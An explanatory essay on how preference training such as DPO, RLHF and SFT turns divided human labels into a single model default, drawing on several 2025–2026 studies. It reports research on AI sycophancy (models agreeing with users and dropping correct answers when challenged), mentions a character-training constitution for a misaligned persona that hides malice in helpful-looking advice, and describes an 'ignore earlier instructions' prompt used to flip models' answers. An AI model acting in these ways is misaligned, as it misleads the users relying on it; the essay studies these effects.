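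With more than two answers, the majority's favourite may not win. Suppose the 600 cautious people rank keeping the job first, starting at weekends second and resigning third. The 400 bold ones rank starting at weekends first, resigning second and keeping the job third. If everyone votes by their ranking on each pair of answers, keeping the job gets 60% of the votes against either alternative. Starting at weekends gets 40% against keeping the job and 100% against resigning, so it has the higher average, at 70%.

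Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues showed in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) that, with enough data, DPO's scores follow this average win rate, known as the Borda count. The compromise therefore gets the highest score, even though a majority would rather the sister kept her job. But if resigning makes up less than a fifth of the sampled answers and the other two are equally common, keeping the job scores higher than the compromise. The developer can thus change which answer scores highest by changing which answers people see, even if nobody's preferences change.

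If a single Bradley–Terry model describes the pooled votes exactly, the ideal scores don't depend on how the developer samples answers. But the pooled votes of people with different preferences generally don't fit such a model. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, studied identity preference optimisation, a relative of DPO whose ideal solution is easier to write down. They proved that for some transitive sets of majority preferences, the best response can rank anywhere except last, depending on the sampling.

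Sampling matters more when developers repeat the process, each time asking people to compare the latest model's answers and then using that model as the next reference. In the two-answer bakery example, each round at β = 1 multiplies the odds of recommending the job by 1.5, so the model recommends it 60% of the time after one round, 69% after two and 98% after ten. Ten rounds at β = 1 have the same effect as one round at β = 0.1.

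Chen and colleagues proved that such loops can collapse onto extreme answers when preferences follow a clear order, and can oscillate when preferences form a cycle. They found similar behaviour for DPO. Less aggressive updates and more varied sampling can keep the process stable, so the risk of collapse depends on the settings.

### Groups that the votes can't reveal

Anonymous votes often prevent a developer from finding the cautious and bold groups in the data and treating them separately. Suppose half the people in one population rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, while in a second population all six possible rankings are equally common. If each person compares only one pair, the votes on every pair split evenly in both populations, so no amount of this data can distinguish them. Asking people to rank all three answers would reveal the difference, because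 nobody in the first population puts B first.

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) proved more generally that comparisons of two responses can't identify hidden types of preference when each person supplies limited data, even if the number of people is infinite. Rankings of three or more responses can identify these types, even if the rankings are incomplete.

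Shirali and colleagues argue that a single model for a mixed population should maximise people's average score, which nobody can learn from anonymous comparisons. If every comparison comes with another by the same person, an adjusted version of DPO can get closer to that goal. If every type of person votes on every pair, a DPO-style loss can find that model with enough data, but it uses only the pairs on which all the types agree. They prove that no loss of this kind can use the other pairs and still guarantee finding that model. Developers who want to learn from the disagreements have to train separate reward models, which is more expensive.

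### Losses before training begins

Some disagreement disappears before training. If a developer takes a majority vote on each pair and keeps only the winner, a 51/49 split becomes a unanimous label. SFT on the winners would then also produce the majority's answer 100% of the time, and no choice of β would restore the minority's votes.

*Hidden Consensus* examined this step with 20 people in Malaysia. For each of 107 prompts, three of them marked three AI-written responses as acceptable or not. At least two responses had majority support on 79% of the prompts, so choosing one winner would discard an answer that most of the raters accepted. One set of responses won 57 prompts and the others won 36 and 14, even though the three sets had majority support on nearly equal numbers of prompts (79, 80 and 73).

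The 79% figure is close to what chance would produce. The participants accepted 65% of all the responses, and if each judgment had been an independent draw with that probability of acceptance, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-supported responses. The study shows that people often accept several answers, and that picking one winner hides this. It is weaker evidence that the discarded answers belonged to distinct cultural groups, and the researchers didn't train a model to see what difference the labels would make.

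If people are indifferent between two acceptable answers, asking them to choose will produce a pooled vote that is close to even, and DPO will leave the reference model's odds roughly as they were. Diversity is lost when a near-tie is recorded as a clear win.

### What happens when training allows for disagreement

Scores depend on the prompt as well as the response, so context can separate groups without any change to DPO. Suppose people write their own prompts and vote on the answers, and 80% of each group write in a way that reflects their outlook. Cautious-sounding prompts then come from 480 cautious people and 80 bold ones, and bold-sounding prompts come from 320 bold people and 120 cautious ones. At β = 0.1, the model almost always gives the advice preferred by the majority of people who write that kind of prompt. The 200 people whose prompts sound like the other group's therefore almost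 always get the advice that group prefers. Someone whose prompt gives no clue to their outlook gets the pooled default.

A more direct test of the argument is to relax the assumption that everyone shares one score, which should change the result if that assumption causes the single default. MixDPO partly relaxes it. The method treats β as a random quantity and learns its distribution from the data, which allows preferences to vary in strength. Imai and colleagues compared MixDPO with DPO on two small models, using PRISM, a dataset with over 1,500 annotators from varied backgrounds. MixDPO separated preferred from rejected answers better than DPO when each demographic subgroup had equal weight, but the average separation over all comparisons was about the same.

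But MixDPO still assumes that everyone prefers the same answer, only more or less strongly. With the same average β, its ideal solution for a 60/40 vote favours the majority at least as much as DPO's. The logistic curve flattens as the gap grows, so averaging over different values of β lowers the predicted vote, and only a wider gap brings it back to 60%. The improvement for subgroups is therefore not evidence that MixDPO preserved minority answers.

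Chidambaram and colleagues remove the assumption. Their version of DPO uses expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating each annotator's likely type and training a model for each type on the preferences of the annotators assigned to it. In the bakery example, a successful run would produce a cautious model and a bold one, so DPO can apparently preserve both views once the annotators are separated by type. To produce a single model, the researchers combine the separate ones in a way that minimises the largest regret of any group. A group's regret is how much worse off it is with the combined model than with the best model for that group. This protects the worst-off group, but some compromise is unavoidable when two groups want incompatible answers to the same prompt.

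A model that can represent differences between users may still learn a single shared reward. In *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim and Kim studied VPL, an earlier method that represents each user's preferences with hidden variables. When there was little data per user and the rest of the model was very flexible, the model could learn to ignore those variables and return to one shared reward. Kim and Kim reduced the problem by adding imaginary annotators with the opposite preferences. Too little data about each person is therefore a cause of the single default, along with the use of a single score.

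### From majority answers to a persona

Suppose that the majority does win on every question. The result may still not be anyone's character. Consider three equally large groups with views about a government's budget:

| | Cut taxes | Raise spending | Balance the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Group 2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Group 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **Yes** |

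Suppose three equal groups of voters each accept that they can't have lower taxes, higher spending and a balanced budget all at once, and each group gives up a different one. Two thirds of voters then support each policy. At β = 0.1, with a reference model that is evenly split on each policy, the ideal solution endorses each one 99.9% of the time. The model's answers therefore support all three, an incoherent position that every voter rejects.

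The mathematics treats each prompt separately, so it can't rule out a coherent persona forming across prompts. Xiao et al. and Gölz et al. both assume that a model can adopt the best distribution of answers for one prompt regardless of what it does on others. Real models use the same weights for every prompt, so training on one question affects the answers to others. This could produce a coherent persona if models tend to generalise from scattered answers to a type of person who might give them. That tendency would follow from the persona selection model, the hypothesis that post-training selects a character the base model already learned to portray.

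Even then, it isn't obvious which character the model would learn from the budget votes. It might adopt the views of one of the three groups and drop a policy that most people support, or it might become an optimist who thinks tax cuts pay for themselves. The votes are symmetrical between the groups, so any preference the model showed for one of them would have to come from pretraining, SFT or chance.

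When models are trained separately on different populations, a small β, like always giving the majority answer, can shrink the difference between populations whose majorities agree, but it exaggerates the difference between those whose majorities disagree. At β = 0.1, populations that vote 60/40 and 40/60 on keeping the job would produce models that recommend keeping it 98% and 2% of the time.

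## Training on controlled mixtures of conflicting opinions

Under DPO's ideal solution, a model trained on labels that favour one answer 60% of the time gives that answer 98% of the time, but we can't predict from the formula alone how a model will answer after a real training run. Researchers can test this by fixing the share of labels that favour each side before training. Liu and colleagues did this with survey opinions, using eleven different proportions. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models towards one side of a disagreement and tested whether they could still represent the other.

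### Eleven mixtures of two groups' answers

Liu and colleagues took their questions from OpinionQA, a collection of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. They compared Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people with no education beyond high school, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. They kept only the questions on which the two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale, which left 200 questions for party, 156 for education and 104 for religion. They used half of the questions for training and held back the other half to test whether a lean would spread to questions the model had not seen.

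Each training question appeared in 25 wordings, which made 2,500 examples for party. All eleven versions of the dataset used the same prompts and differed only in their labels, which ranged from 0% to 100% in favour of one group in steps of ten percentage points. In SFT, the label is the answer the model learns to copy. In DPO, every example pairs the two groups' answers, and the label marks which one is preferred. In GRPO, one group's answer is drawn at random, in the same proportions, each time a prompt comes up, and the model is rewarded for each of its eight sampled answers that matches it.

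The experiments started from the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B. Before any training, these models chose the first listed option for at least 94.9% of the questions, whatever it was, so they had no measurable opinions in this format. Every training path therefore began with SFT, which taught the models how to answer. Some models stopped there, and others went on to DPO, to GRPO, or to both in either order. In the main experiment, every stage before the last used a balanced dataset, so that any lean in the models' opinions would come from the last stage.

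### Agreement and amplification

Two scores describe the result. Let $p$ be the share of labels that favour group 1, and let $n_1$ and $n_2$ be the numbers of test questions on which the model's most likely answer matches the majority answer of group 1 and group 2:

$$\text{Agr}(p) = \frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2}, \qquad \text{Amp}(p) = \begin{cases} \text{Agr}(p) - p & \text{if } p > 0.5 \\ p - \text{Agr}(p) & \text{if } p < 0.5 \end{cases}$$

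An agreement score of 0.5 means that the model gives each group's answer equally often. A positive amplification score means that its answers favour the better-represented group more than the labels did. After SFT with 60% Democratic labels, for example, the Llama model had an agreement score of 0.72, equivalent to 72 Democratic and 28 Republican answers on 100 questions. Its amplification score was 0.12, the difference between 0.72 and the 0.60 share in the labels. After a balanced round of SFT followed by DPO on the 60% mixture, the agreement score was 0.75.

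The 98% from DPO's ideal solution is the probability of one answer to one question. This 75% is the share of questions on which the Democratic answer ranked first (an agreement score of 0.75), so the two figures are not directly comparable.

The table shows each training path's average amplification, in percentage points, across the three models, the three pairs of groups and the eight mixtures that were neither balanced nor unanimous. "Covered" questions are those whose reworded versions appeared in training. The average cannot exceed 25 points because the training mixture limits how much amplification is possible. For example, a model trained on 90% Democratic labels can be at most 10 points more Democratic than its data.

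| Training path | Covered questions | Uncovered questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | +15.4 | −5.0 |
| SFT, then DPO | +16.5 | −6.6 |
| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | +12.9 | −8.8 |
| SFT, then GRPO | +8.9 | −7.7 |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | +4.4 | −10.3 |

On covered questions, 44 of the 45 combinations of path, model and group pair showed amplification. The exception was Qwen3 on education, after SFT, GRPO and DPO. Liu and colleagues also found amplification when they used other random seeds or prompt templates, mixed in general training data, or used models that had already been instruction-tuned.

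### How much of the amplification comes from the scoring

Because the agreement score records only the model's top answer, it can show amplification even in a model that learned its labels perfectly. Suppose 60% of all labels were Democratic and the labels were assigned at random to the 25 wordings of each question. The Democratic answer would then have most of the labels on about 85% of questions. A model that reproduced each question's label proportions exactly would rank the Democratic answer first on those questions, for an amplification score of 25 points. Averaged over all eight mixtures, such a model would score about 21 points, more than any path in the table. The 15 points for SFT are therefore no evidence that SFT exaggerates the majority's share of the labels on a given question.

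Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis with the models' full answer probabilities. Amplification fell on every path, most for SFT, but stayed positive. This check has a similar weakness. It measures whether a model's answers are closer to those of real Democrats or real Republicans, and real groups are divided, while the training labels gave only each group's majority answer. If 70% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans say yes to a question, a model that has faithfully learned from 60% Democratic labels says yes 60% of the time, which is 10 points from the Democrats and 30 from the Republicans. Its score on the new measure is 0.75, so it appears to amplify by 15 points.

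The models' confidence is better evidence that DPO narrows them. The researchers measured it on a scale from 0, for probability spread evenly over the answer options, to 1, for all of it on one option. When the labels were evenly split, confidence was below 0.25 after SFT. It rose to about 0.7 after DPO, and then to over 0.9 after GRPO. On a question with two options, 0.25 means the top answer has a probability of about 79%, and 0.7 means about 95%.

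DPO should not do this with a perfectly even vote, since its optimal solution leaves the reference model's odds unchanged. But 25 labels can't split evenly. At β = 0.1, the setting used here, a 13 to 12 split moves an undecided model to 69% for the majority answer, and a 15 to 10 split moves it to 98%. Small accidents in the labelling can therefore become firm opinions. A model trained this way on balanced data would score 0.5 for agreement by being confidently Democratic on half the questions and confidently Republican on the rest, a mix of views that few voters hold.

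### Questions outside the training data

Training also shifted the models' answers towards the labels on questions it hadn't covered. The shift was clearest as the share of Democratic answers in training rose from 30% to 70%, and then levelled off. A model trained only on Democratic answers was not much more Democratic on new questions than one trained on 70%.

The lean carried over better for party than for education. On uncovered questions, the models' average distance from equal agreement was 0.19 to 0.26 for party but only 0.09 to 0.14 for education, and a model that followed the mixture exactly would have averaged 0.27. This may be because political opinions cluster more recognisably. You can predict someone's view on taxes better from their view on gun control than from whether they have a college degree. If so, the models learned something about a type of person as well as a list of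 answers. But the uncovered questions came from the same surveys and topics, so this is modest generalisation.

Because agreement scores level off, training can compress differences between populations that lean the same way. On covered questions about education, DPO with 70% of labels for graduates produced an agreement score of 0.97. Labels from a second population that agreed unanimously with the graduates could raise that score by at most 0.03, so the 30-point difference between the two populations' labels would nearly disappear in the models. Models trained on opposing labels stayed far apart. Llama scored 0.00 after SFT on purely Republican labels and 0.98 after SFT on purely Democratic labels.

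### What reasoning changes

In another version of the experiment, the models wrote out their reasoning before they answered. For SFT and DPO, the researchers had GPT-5.4 write a short first-person justification for the answer each label favoured, and trained the models on the justification and answer together. Agreement on covered questions then followed the mixture almost one for one, and the amplification score became slightly negative for the two paths that ended in DPO.

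With reasoning, a model trained on 60% Democratic labels gives Democratic answers to about 60% of the questions, but it commits to one side on each question. The models' confidence in each answer was close to 1 at every mixture, including the balanced one. Someone who asks about one policy therefore still gets a single firm view, with no sign that the training data was divided.

### Undoing an existing lean

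A developer who finds that a model favours one group may try to correct it with more training. Liu and colleagues made eleven Llama models whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99, then trained each further on all eleven mixtures.

Whatever its original lean, a model given more SFT agreed equally with the two parties when somewhere between 40% and 60% of the training answers were Democratic. DPO preserved much more of the original lean, and a balanced dataset left each model roughly where it was. A model first trained with SFT on purely Republican answers stayed Republican after DPO with 60% Democratic labels, became neutral at 70%, and turned Democratic only at 80% or more.

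This fits the mathematics of DPO quite well. At β = 0.1, a 70/30 vote multiplies the reference model's odds by about 4,800, which is the right size of increase for a model that initially gave the Democratic answer about once in 5,000 attempts.

GRPO did not shift the Republican model, even with 100% Democratic labels. If all eight of the model's sampled answers choose the Republican option, none scores noticeably above the average, which leaves little training signal. Models trained with both DPO and GRPO were also hard to shift. When GRPO came last, 4 of the 11 Llama models, 5 of the Qwen models and 8 of the OLMo models never reached equal agreement on any mixture.

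This makes the low amplification from SFT followed by DPO and GRPO less impressive. DPO had left those models with most of their probability on a few answers, so GRPO had little variety to work with. The models didn't exaggerate the last dataset because training on it hardly changed them.

### Equal scores, unequal firmness

Two models with the same agreement score can differ in how easily someone can talk them out of it. Liu and colleagues tried five ways of pushing 297 Llama models towards the group they agreed with less. Three of these acted on a finished model:

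- a note in the prompt that most people, or most researchers, give the other answer
- an instruction to ignore earlier instructions and give the other answer
- a vector added to the model's internal activations, which shifts it towards the other group.

The remaining two methods changed the model's weights. One halved the effect of the last training stage, and the other trained the model on 40 examples of the opposing group's answers. The flip rate is the share of the model's original answers for its favoured group that switched to the opposing group's answer.

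The first round of SFT had a lasting effect. The instruction to ignore earlier instructions flipped 33% of answers on average when that round had been balanced. When it had been one-sided, the instruction flipped 7% if later training kept the lean and 5% if later training changed it. By contrast, halving the last stage's change to the weights flipped 2% of answers in models that had kept their first lean and 32% in models that had lost it. A lean acquired late can apparently be added without replacing an earlier one, and be easily removed.

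The results were similar for Qwen and OLMo, except with the activation vector. However, one-sided SFT leaves a model almost certain of its answers, while balanced SFT leaves it unsure, so the flip rates may reflect this difference more than the order of events.

Political leanings also spread from one model to another. The researchers took Llama models trained towards opposing political views and collected their answers to 5,000 questions from each of three ordinary test sets, covering word puzzles, general knowledge and school arithmetic. They then trained three smaller models, two of them from other families, on those answers. In every combination, the students of the two opposing teachers differed in the same direction as their teachers, although the training data contained no opinion questions. Companies that use the same teacher could therefore give their models a shared outlook without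 putting any opinions into their datasets.

All of these results depend on treating a group's most common answer as the group's opinion. On many of the questions, Democrats and Republicans gave similar spreads of answers and differed only in which option was slightly ahead. The experiment can show how a model responds when the proportions of two labels change, but not how well the model represents Republicans who disagree with most of their party.

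### Training towards one side

Dierking and colleagues mostly used labels that all favoured the same kind of answer. They worked with CDEval, a set of 2,953 everyday dilemmas based on the psychologist Geert Hofstede's six cultural dimensions. Each dilemma has two reasonable answers, one for each end, or pole, of a dimension. A question about uncertainty, for instance, asks whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. Other dimensions contrast individual goals with obligations to a group, or respect for hierarchy with an equal voice for everyone.

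For each dimension, the researchers trained one copy of a model towards each pole, which made twelve runs. They used SFT on Llama 3.1, Gemma 4 and GPT-4.1 mini, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama 3.1. They held out every question about work and family, along with a third of the questions on other subjects.

They tested each model for a single default, which they call default collapse, and for lost steerability. A model counted as steerable on a question only if it picked the matching answer both when told to favour one pole and when told to favour the other.

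| Llama 3.1, unseen questions | Before training | After SFT towards one pole |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained pole by default | 50% | 100% |
| Follows instructions towards both poles | 88% | 0.9% |
| Recognises both poles | 76% | 11% |

The 50% is an average over runs towards opposite poles, so the original model wasn't necessarily neutral on each dimension. Steerability had dropped to 27% after 48 training steps. The training left out work and family, but the results for them were nearly the same, with a default of 99% and steerability of 1% for each. The model had learned, for example, to favour planning wherever it was an option.

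These runs are some of the clearest evidence against a general tendency towards one persona. Copies of the same model, trained on opposite labels, ended up with opposite defaults on all six dimensions. One view took over within each copy, but this isn't compression, because the two copies differed as much as their training data did.

The collapse in steerability looks less complete in free-form answers. An AI judge rated these from 1 to 7, where 4 was neutral and 7 meant that the answer fully adopted the requested pole. For instructions towards the pole that training had opposed, such as an open itinerary rather than a detailed plan, the average fell from 6.28 to 5.12. At an earlier checkpoint, the model almost never chose the opposed option in multiple-choice questions, but its free-form answers still scored 4.89.

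### Cannot or will not

A model that fails to follow an instruction may be unable to identify the answer the instruction calls for, or it may be able to identify that answer and still give a different one. Dierking and colleagues distinguished these cases with a recognition test, in which they showed the model a description of one pole and the two possible answers, and asked which answer expressed that pole. A failure to follow instructions is a "won't" failure if the model recognises both poles, and a "can't" failure if it also fails the recognition test.

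Most steering failures were "can't" failures, and recognition fell about as fast as steerability. But "can't" may be too strong a label. The trained model recognised both poles on only 11% of questions, while random guessing would do so on about a quarter. Scoring below chance suggests that the model habitually picks the trained answer to anything that looks like one of these questions. It would then be right about one pole and wrong about the other, and would fail the test even if it still knew what both poles meant. Its free-form answers also suggest that it still had some grasp of the opposing view.

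The researchers quickly repaired the collapsed Llama models by training them further on recognition questions alone, with correct answers for both poles. Recognition rose to 94% and steerability to 95%, both above where they had started, while the models still chose the trained pole by default on 90% of questions. In free-form answers, instructions towards either pole scored 6.63. So a developer can apparently keep a default and restore users' ability to override it.

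The repair had side effects in some runs. In the model trained to favour short-term over long-term concerns, the default fell to 35%. In another model, only 21% of the free-form answers were still usable. The researchers also point out that recognition prompts closely resemble steering prompts, so the recovery may partly come from practice at a similar task.

A smaller experiment used Pew survey questions, with very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans as the two sides. The original model took the liberal side on 82% of questions. After one-sided SFT, average steerability on politics fell from 46% to 31% even though recognition rose from 13% to 33%, so a loss of recognition can't explain the drop. Recognition training still raised both scores, to 64% for recognition and 66% for steerability.

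Dierking and colleagues say their set-up is not meant to describe deployed models, whose training mixes many goals and values. They ran each configuration once, so nobody knows how much the figures would vary with another random seed. The multiple-choice scores also compare only the probabilities of the letters A and B, even where most of the trained model's probability was on something else. This hardly matters for SFT, since the six runs that kept at least 80% of their probability on the two letters showed the same collapse, but it matters more for RLHF.

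### Stronger and weaker pressure

Dierking and colleagues use β for the inverse of DPO's β, so larger values in their paper let the model move further from the reference model and give the preferences more weight. Their β of 20 is equivalent to a DPO β of 0.05. The values below follow DPO's convention.

With DPO, the model's default collapsed almost completely to one side at every setting, from β = 2 to β = 0.05. Steerability stayed above 80% at β = 2 but fell below 25% at β = 0.05. A model can therefore take on a one-sided default well before it loses the ability to express other opinions when steered.

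RLHF needed more optimisation pressure, which meant a lower β. The models chose the trained pole 52% of the time at β = 0.2, 69% at β = 0.05 and 92% at β = 0.001. The reward models had trained for only six or seven steps and typically scored the two answers less than half a point apart, so a moderate β didn't magnify the difference much.

The weak settings produced something close to real compression. At β = 0.1, both copies trained on the hierarchy dimension favoured an equal voice, although one had been rewarded for deferring to authority. Opposite rewards also led to the same default on three other dimensions, and each time the base model already had that default. When training is too weak to overcome a model's original inclinations, models trained on opposing preferences can stay alike. This evidence is only suggestive, because these models gave the two answers a combined probability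 of just 19%, so their ranking of the two may be a poor guide to how they would normally respond.

### When some of the labels disagree

The researchers also introduced disagreement into the RLHF runs by reversing the preferred answer on a random 25% or 45% of the training questions before fitting the reward model. At β = 0.001, the model defaulted to the majority's pole 93% of the time with 25% of the labels reversed, compared with 92% when the labels were unanimous. With 45% reversed, it did so 70% of the time.

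A quarter of the data thus had no visible effect on the default, because the reward models in effect treated the dissenting labels as mistakes about a general rule. Those trained with 25% dissent scored the majority's answer higher on at least 90% of unseen questions about familiar subjects. In DPO's mathematics, a single default arises differently, when a split vote on one question leads to a lopsided answer to that question. Here each question had only one label, and the majority view spread from the questions labelled with it to those labelled with the dissenting view.

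With 45% dissent, the reward models performed closer to chance, and their scores for the two answers were usually within 0.01 of each other. At β = 0.001, even a gap of 0.01 multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer by about 22,000. The default reached 70% rather than 100% largely because the reward models scored the minority's answer higher on many questions.

However, the random reversals in this experiment are a rather poor imitation of a minority, because they contain no pattern for a model to learn. Real dissenters tend to disagree about the same things for the same reasons, and a model might be able to learn that pattern.

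### Training towards a chosen mixture

Dierking and colleagues also propose a way to keep more than one view in the default. A developer specifies how often each perspective should appear, as a target distribution $q$, and training adds a penalty for straying from it. If $\lambda$ is the weight of this penalty and $\beta$ has its DPO meaning, the ideal share of perspective $s$ is

$$p^*(s) \propto p_{\text{RLHF}}(s)^{1-a}\; q(s)^{a}, \qquad a = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\beta}$$

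where $p_{\text{RLHF}}$ is the share it would have under ordinary RLHF. In the bakery example, ordinary training at β = 0.1 recommends keeping the job 98% of the time. With a target of 60% and $\lambda = 0.1$, the recommendation drops to about 90%. With $\lambda = 0.9$ it drops to 68%. Among responses that take the same view, the penalty leaves the relative probabilities as they were, so training can still favour clear and helpful ways of putting it.

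The practical version, called stance-distribution matching, uses one AI judge to decide which prompts involve the relevant disagreement and another to place each answer on a seven-point scale. In two preliminary tests, a Llama model moved towards the rewarded pole of one dimension while its answers on a second dimension moved closer to the target.

The method applies the target to all relevant prompts together, because estimating the mixture for each prompt would take too many samples. A model could therefore meet a 60/40 target by always giving cautious advice about money and bold advice about travel. The researchers consider a target across prompts more natural than one that makes a model give different opinions when someone repeats a question. But the sister with the bakery would still hear only one side. The researchers leave open whether the method also preserves steerability and who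 should choose the target.

### Which stage is responsible

The evidence so far doesn't show that preference optimisation is specifically responsible for the compression. In the OpinionQA experiment, SFT alone had nearly the same amplification score as SFT followed by DPO. In the cultural experiment, SFT produced a complete default collapse without any preference pairs. DPO's distinctive effect was to make models more confident in their answers when the labels were divided, and to preserve whatever lean they already had.

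However, the two experiments did not give the methods the same kind of data. Dierking and colleagues used only one side's answers for SFT, so a model that learns to copy them should end up on that side. Liu and colleagues used answers from both sides. They also cite *Value drifts*, a 2026 paper by Bhatia and colleagues, as evidence that different training methods can instil different values from the same dataset, and that the effect of a later stage can depend on what earlier stages taught. Their own results on undoing a lean agree with the second point.

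To see where a disposition enters ordinary training, researchers need models whose developers have released a copy from each stage. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, used three: SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B. They studied sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, which researchers often attribute to people's preference for agreeable answers. One of their tests counts how often a model sides with an opinion that the user has just stated. Another counts how often it gives up a correct answer when the user objects, and a third looks for excessive reassurance in personal advice. Averaged over the three models, the scores were:

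| Sycophancy score | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with stated opinions | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Gives up correct answers | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Reassures and avoids challenge | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Most of the change in sycophancy came before the preference stage. In all nine combinations of test and model, the SFT version was at least 92% as sycophantic as the version after preference training. The preference stage raised the score in only four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 points. OLMo's agreement with stated opinions rose most after the preference stage, from 82% to 94%, during a final round of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

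Yang and colleagues also looked for the source of the sycophancy in the training data. They found a direction in each model's internal activations that could increase or decrease its sycophancy, and measured how strongly each dataset activated it. The four highest-scoring datasets for every model were SFT datasets, and SFT used much more data overall. The researchers note that these scores are suggestive but don't prove that a dataset caused the behaviour.

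In these three models, sycophancy was mostly in place before preference training began, even though human preferences are an obvious explanation for it. This weakens a common argument for compression, that preference training must be the reason assistants resemble one another. However, sycophancy is only one disposition, and agreeing with every user is nearly the opposite of pressing one set of values on all of them. Ziaei's survey simulations showed a similar pattern, with most of the loss of variety occurring during SFT and variety recovering slightly in the first round of DPO.

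But a trait that a model picks up during SFT may have originated in another model's preference training. Developers often fill SFT datasets with answers written by earlier chat models, which went through preference training. A student that copies those answers could acquire the teacher's preference-trained habits during SFT, and researchers comparing only the student's training stages would attribute those habits to imitation.

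## Separate models trained on different constitutions and countries' values

Open Character Training, published by Maiya and colleagues in November 2025, also trains its students on another model's answers. But the teacher follows a different constitution for each persona, so we can ask how much of the difference between constitutions carries over to the students. Seven of the 11 constitutions mostly concern manner: sarcastic, humorous, poetic, mathematical, nonchalant, impulsive and remorseful. The other four describe a sycophant who excuses every mistake, a gentle assistant that loves all living beings, a candid one that puts human flourishing first, and a misaligned one that hides malice in helpful-looking advice.

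Maiya and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B separately on each constitution, which produced 33 models. All three were chat assistants before the experiment, so each already had a character.

### From a constitution to a persona

The first stage uses DPO to raise the probability of in-character answers from the teacher, GLM 4.5 Air, relative to the student's own answers. Only the teacher has the constitution in its instructions at this stage. Some prompts come from a general dataset, and others give the persona something to react to.

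Within one constitution, the labels never conflict, because the in-character answer is always marked as preferred. The labels also favour the teacher's own habits, whichever constitution it is following.

The second stage is SFT on text that the student model writes about itself. After DPO, the student answers ten reflective prompts 1,000 times each, including a request for its own Wikipedia-style biography. The nonchalant Llama wrote in its biography that its name stood for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". The student also holds 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. Its instructions include the constitution while it writes, but the researchers remove the constitution before training on the resulting 12,000 transcripts.

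The introspective stage sometimes changed defaults that DPO had left in place. The original Llama's haiku tended to be about winter, twilight or moonlight. The humorous version still wrote about snowflakes after DPO, but after the introspective stage its haiku began "My thoughts are popcorn". This is only an anecdote, but it suggests a model can learn to prefer funny answers in general without changing its habits on a particular request.

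### The trait-preference test

To measure the resulting personas, Maiya and colleagues gave each model two single-word traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt one without revealing which. The model then answered an ordinary user's prompt, and GLM 4.5 Air judged which trait the answer showed. The researchers drew the pairs at random from about 150 traits and collected 25,000 judged responses. From these they calculated Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. A trait's score rises when the model picks it over a highly rated trait.

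The researchers did not ask models to describe their own personalities, since such descriptions are a poor guide to behaviour. They varied the instruction, asking a model to choose the trait it would most like to adopt, the one that felt most like itself, or one at random.

Before training, Qwen favoured being methodical and formal, Llama more often chose a colloquial manner, and Gemma's highest-scoring trait was "anxious". Differences like these explain the initial rank correlation of 0.44. The correlation of 0.87 after training appears alongside results for the loving constitution, so it apparently describes only one of the 11 personas. This is good evidence that three quite different assistants can learn much the same loving manner from one constitution.

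Some of the rise may have come from the models' preferences becoming stronger. Each trait appeared in about 330 comparisons, which leaves a sampling error of around 20 Elo points. If a model has only weak preferences, errors of this size reorder its traits and lower its correlation with every other model. Character training spread the scores out, so the same errors would lower the correlations less, even if the models' underlying preferences had not become more similar.

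The choice of judge could also have raised the correlation. GLM 4.5 Air generated the gentle answers used to train the students, and it also rated the students' own answers for gentleness. If three students had learned its standard of gentleness, its ratings would make them look more alike than ratings from a judge with a different standard. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge the risk of circularity and recommend human raters and other judges.

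Researchers could measure compression by correlating the trait rankings of two models, such as the loving and sarcastic Llamas, and comparing that correlation with how similar the two constitutions were to begin with. Anyone could do this, because Maiya and colleagues released their models and training data.

In the published comparisons, the loving and flourishing constitutions both made Llama less likely to choose traits such as arrogance, but the flourishing model put more weight on ethics and the loving one was more contemplative. The misaligned constitution had roughly the opposite effect, making Llama more argumentative and less remorseful. The similarities and differences between the profiles therefore broadly matched those between the constitutions, as we would expect if training worked properly. In one of the paper's robustness tests, a classifier identified the 11 personas from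 single responses quite reliably. That rules out complete compression, but it doesn't show how far apart the models are, because a classifier can succeed by spotting small, consistent differences.

### EigenBench: models judging one another

*Side Effects of Character Training*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, compares different constitutions using a single starting model. It uses a scoring method from *EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025), in which a group of models take turns answering and judging. Two models answer the same scenario, and a third decides which answer fits a given constitution better, or declares a tie. Only the judge is given the constitution, and it isn't told which models wrote the answers. It judges each pair in both orders, and if it picks a different winner each time, the result counts as a tie.

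EigenBench then fits a version of the Bradley–Terry model that lets judges read the same constitution differently. Each judge $i$ has a list of numbers $u_i$ for the aspects of the constitution it pays attention to, and each contestant $j$ has a matching list $v_j$ for how well it does on them. Leaving out ties, judge $i$'s trust in model $j$ is

$$T_{ij} = \frac{\exp(u_i \cdot v_j)}{\sum_k \exp(u_i \cdot v_k)}$$

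and the models' final scores $t$ satisfy

$$t_j = \sum_i t_i\, T_{ij}$$

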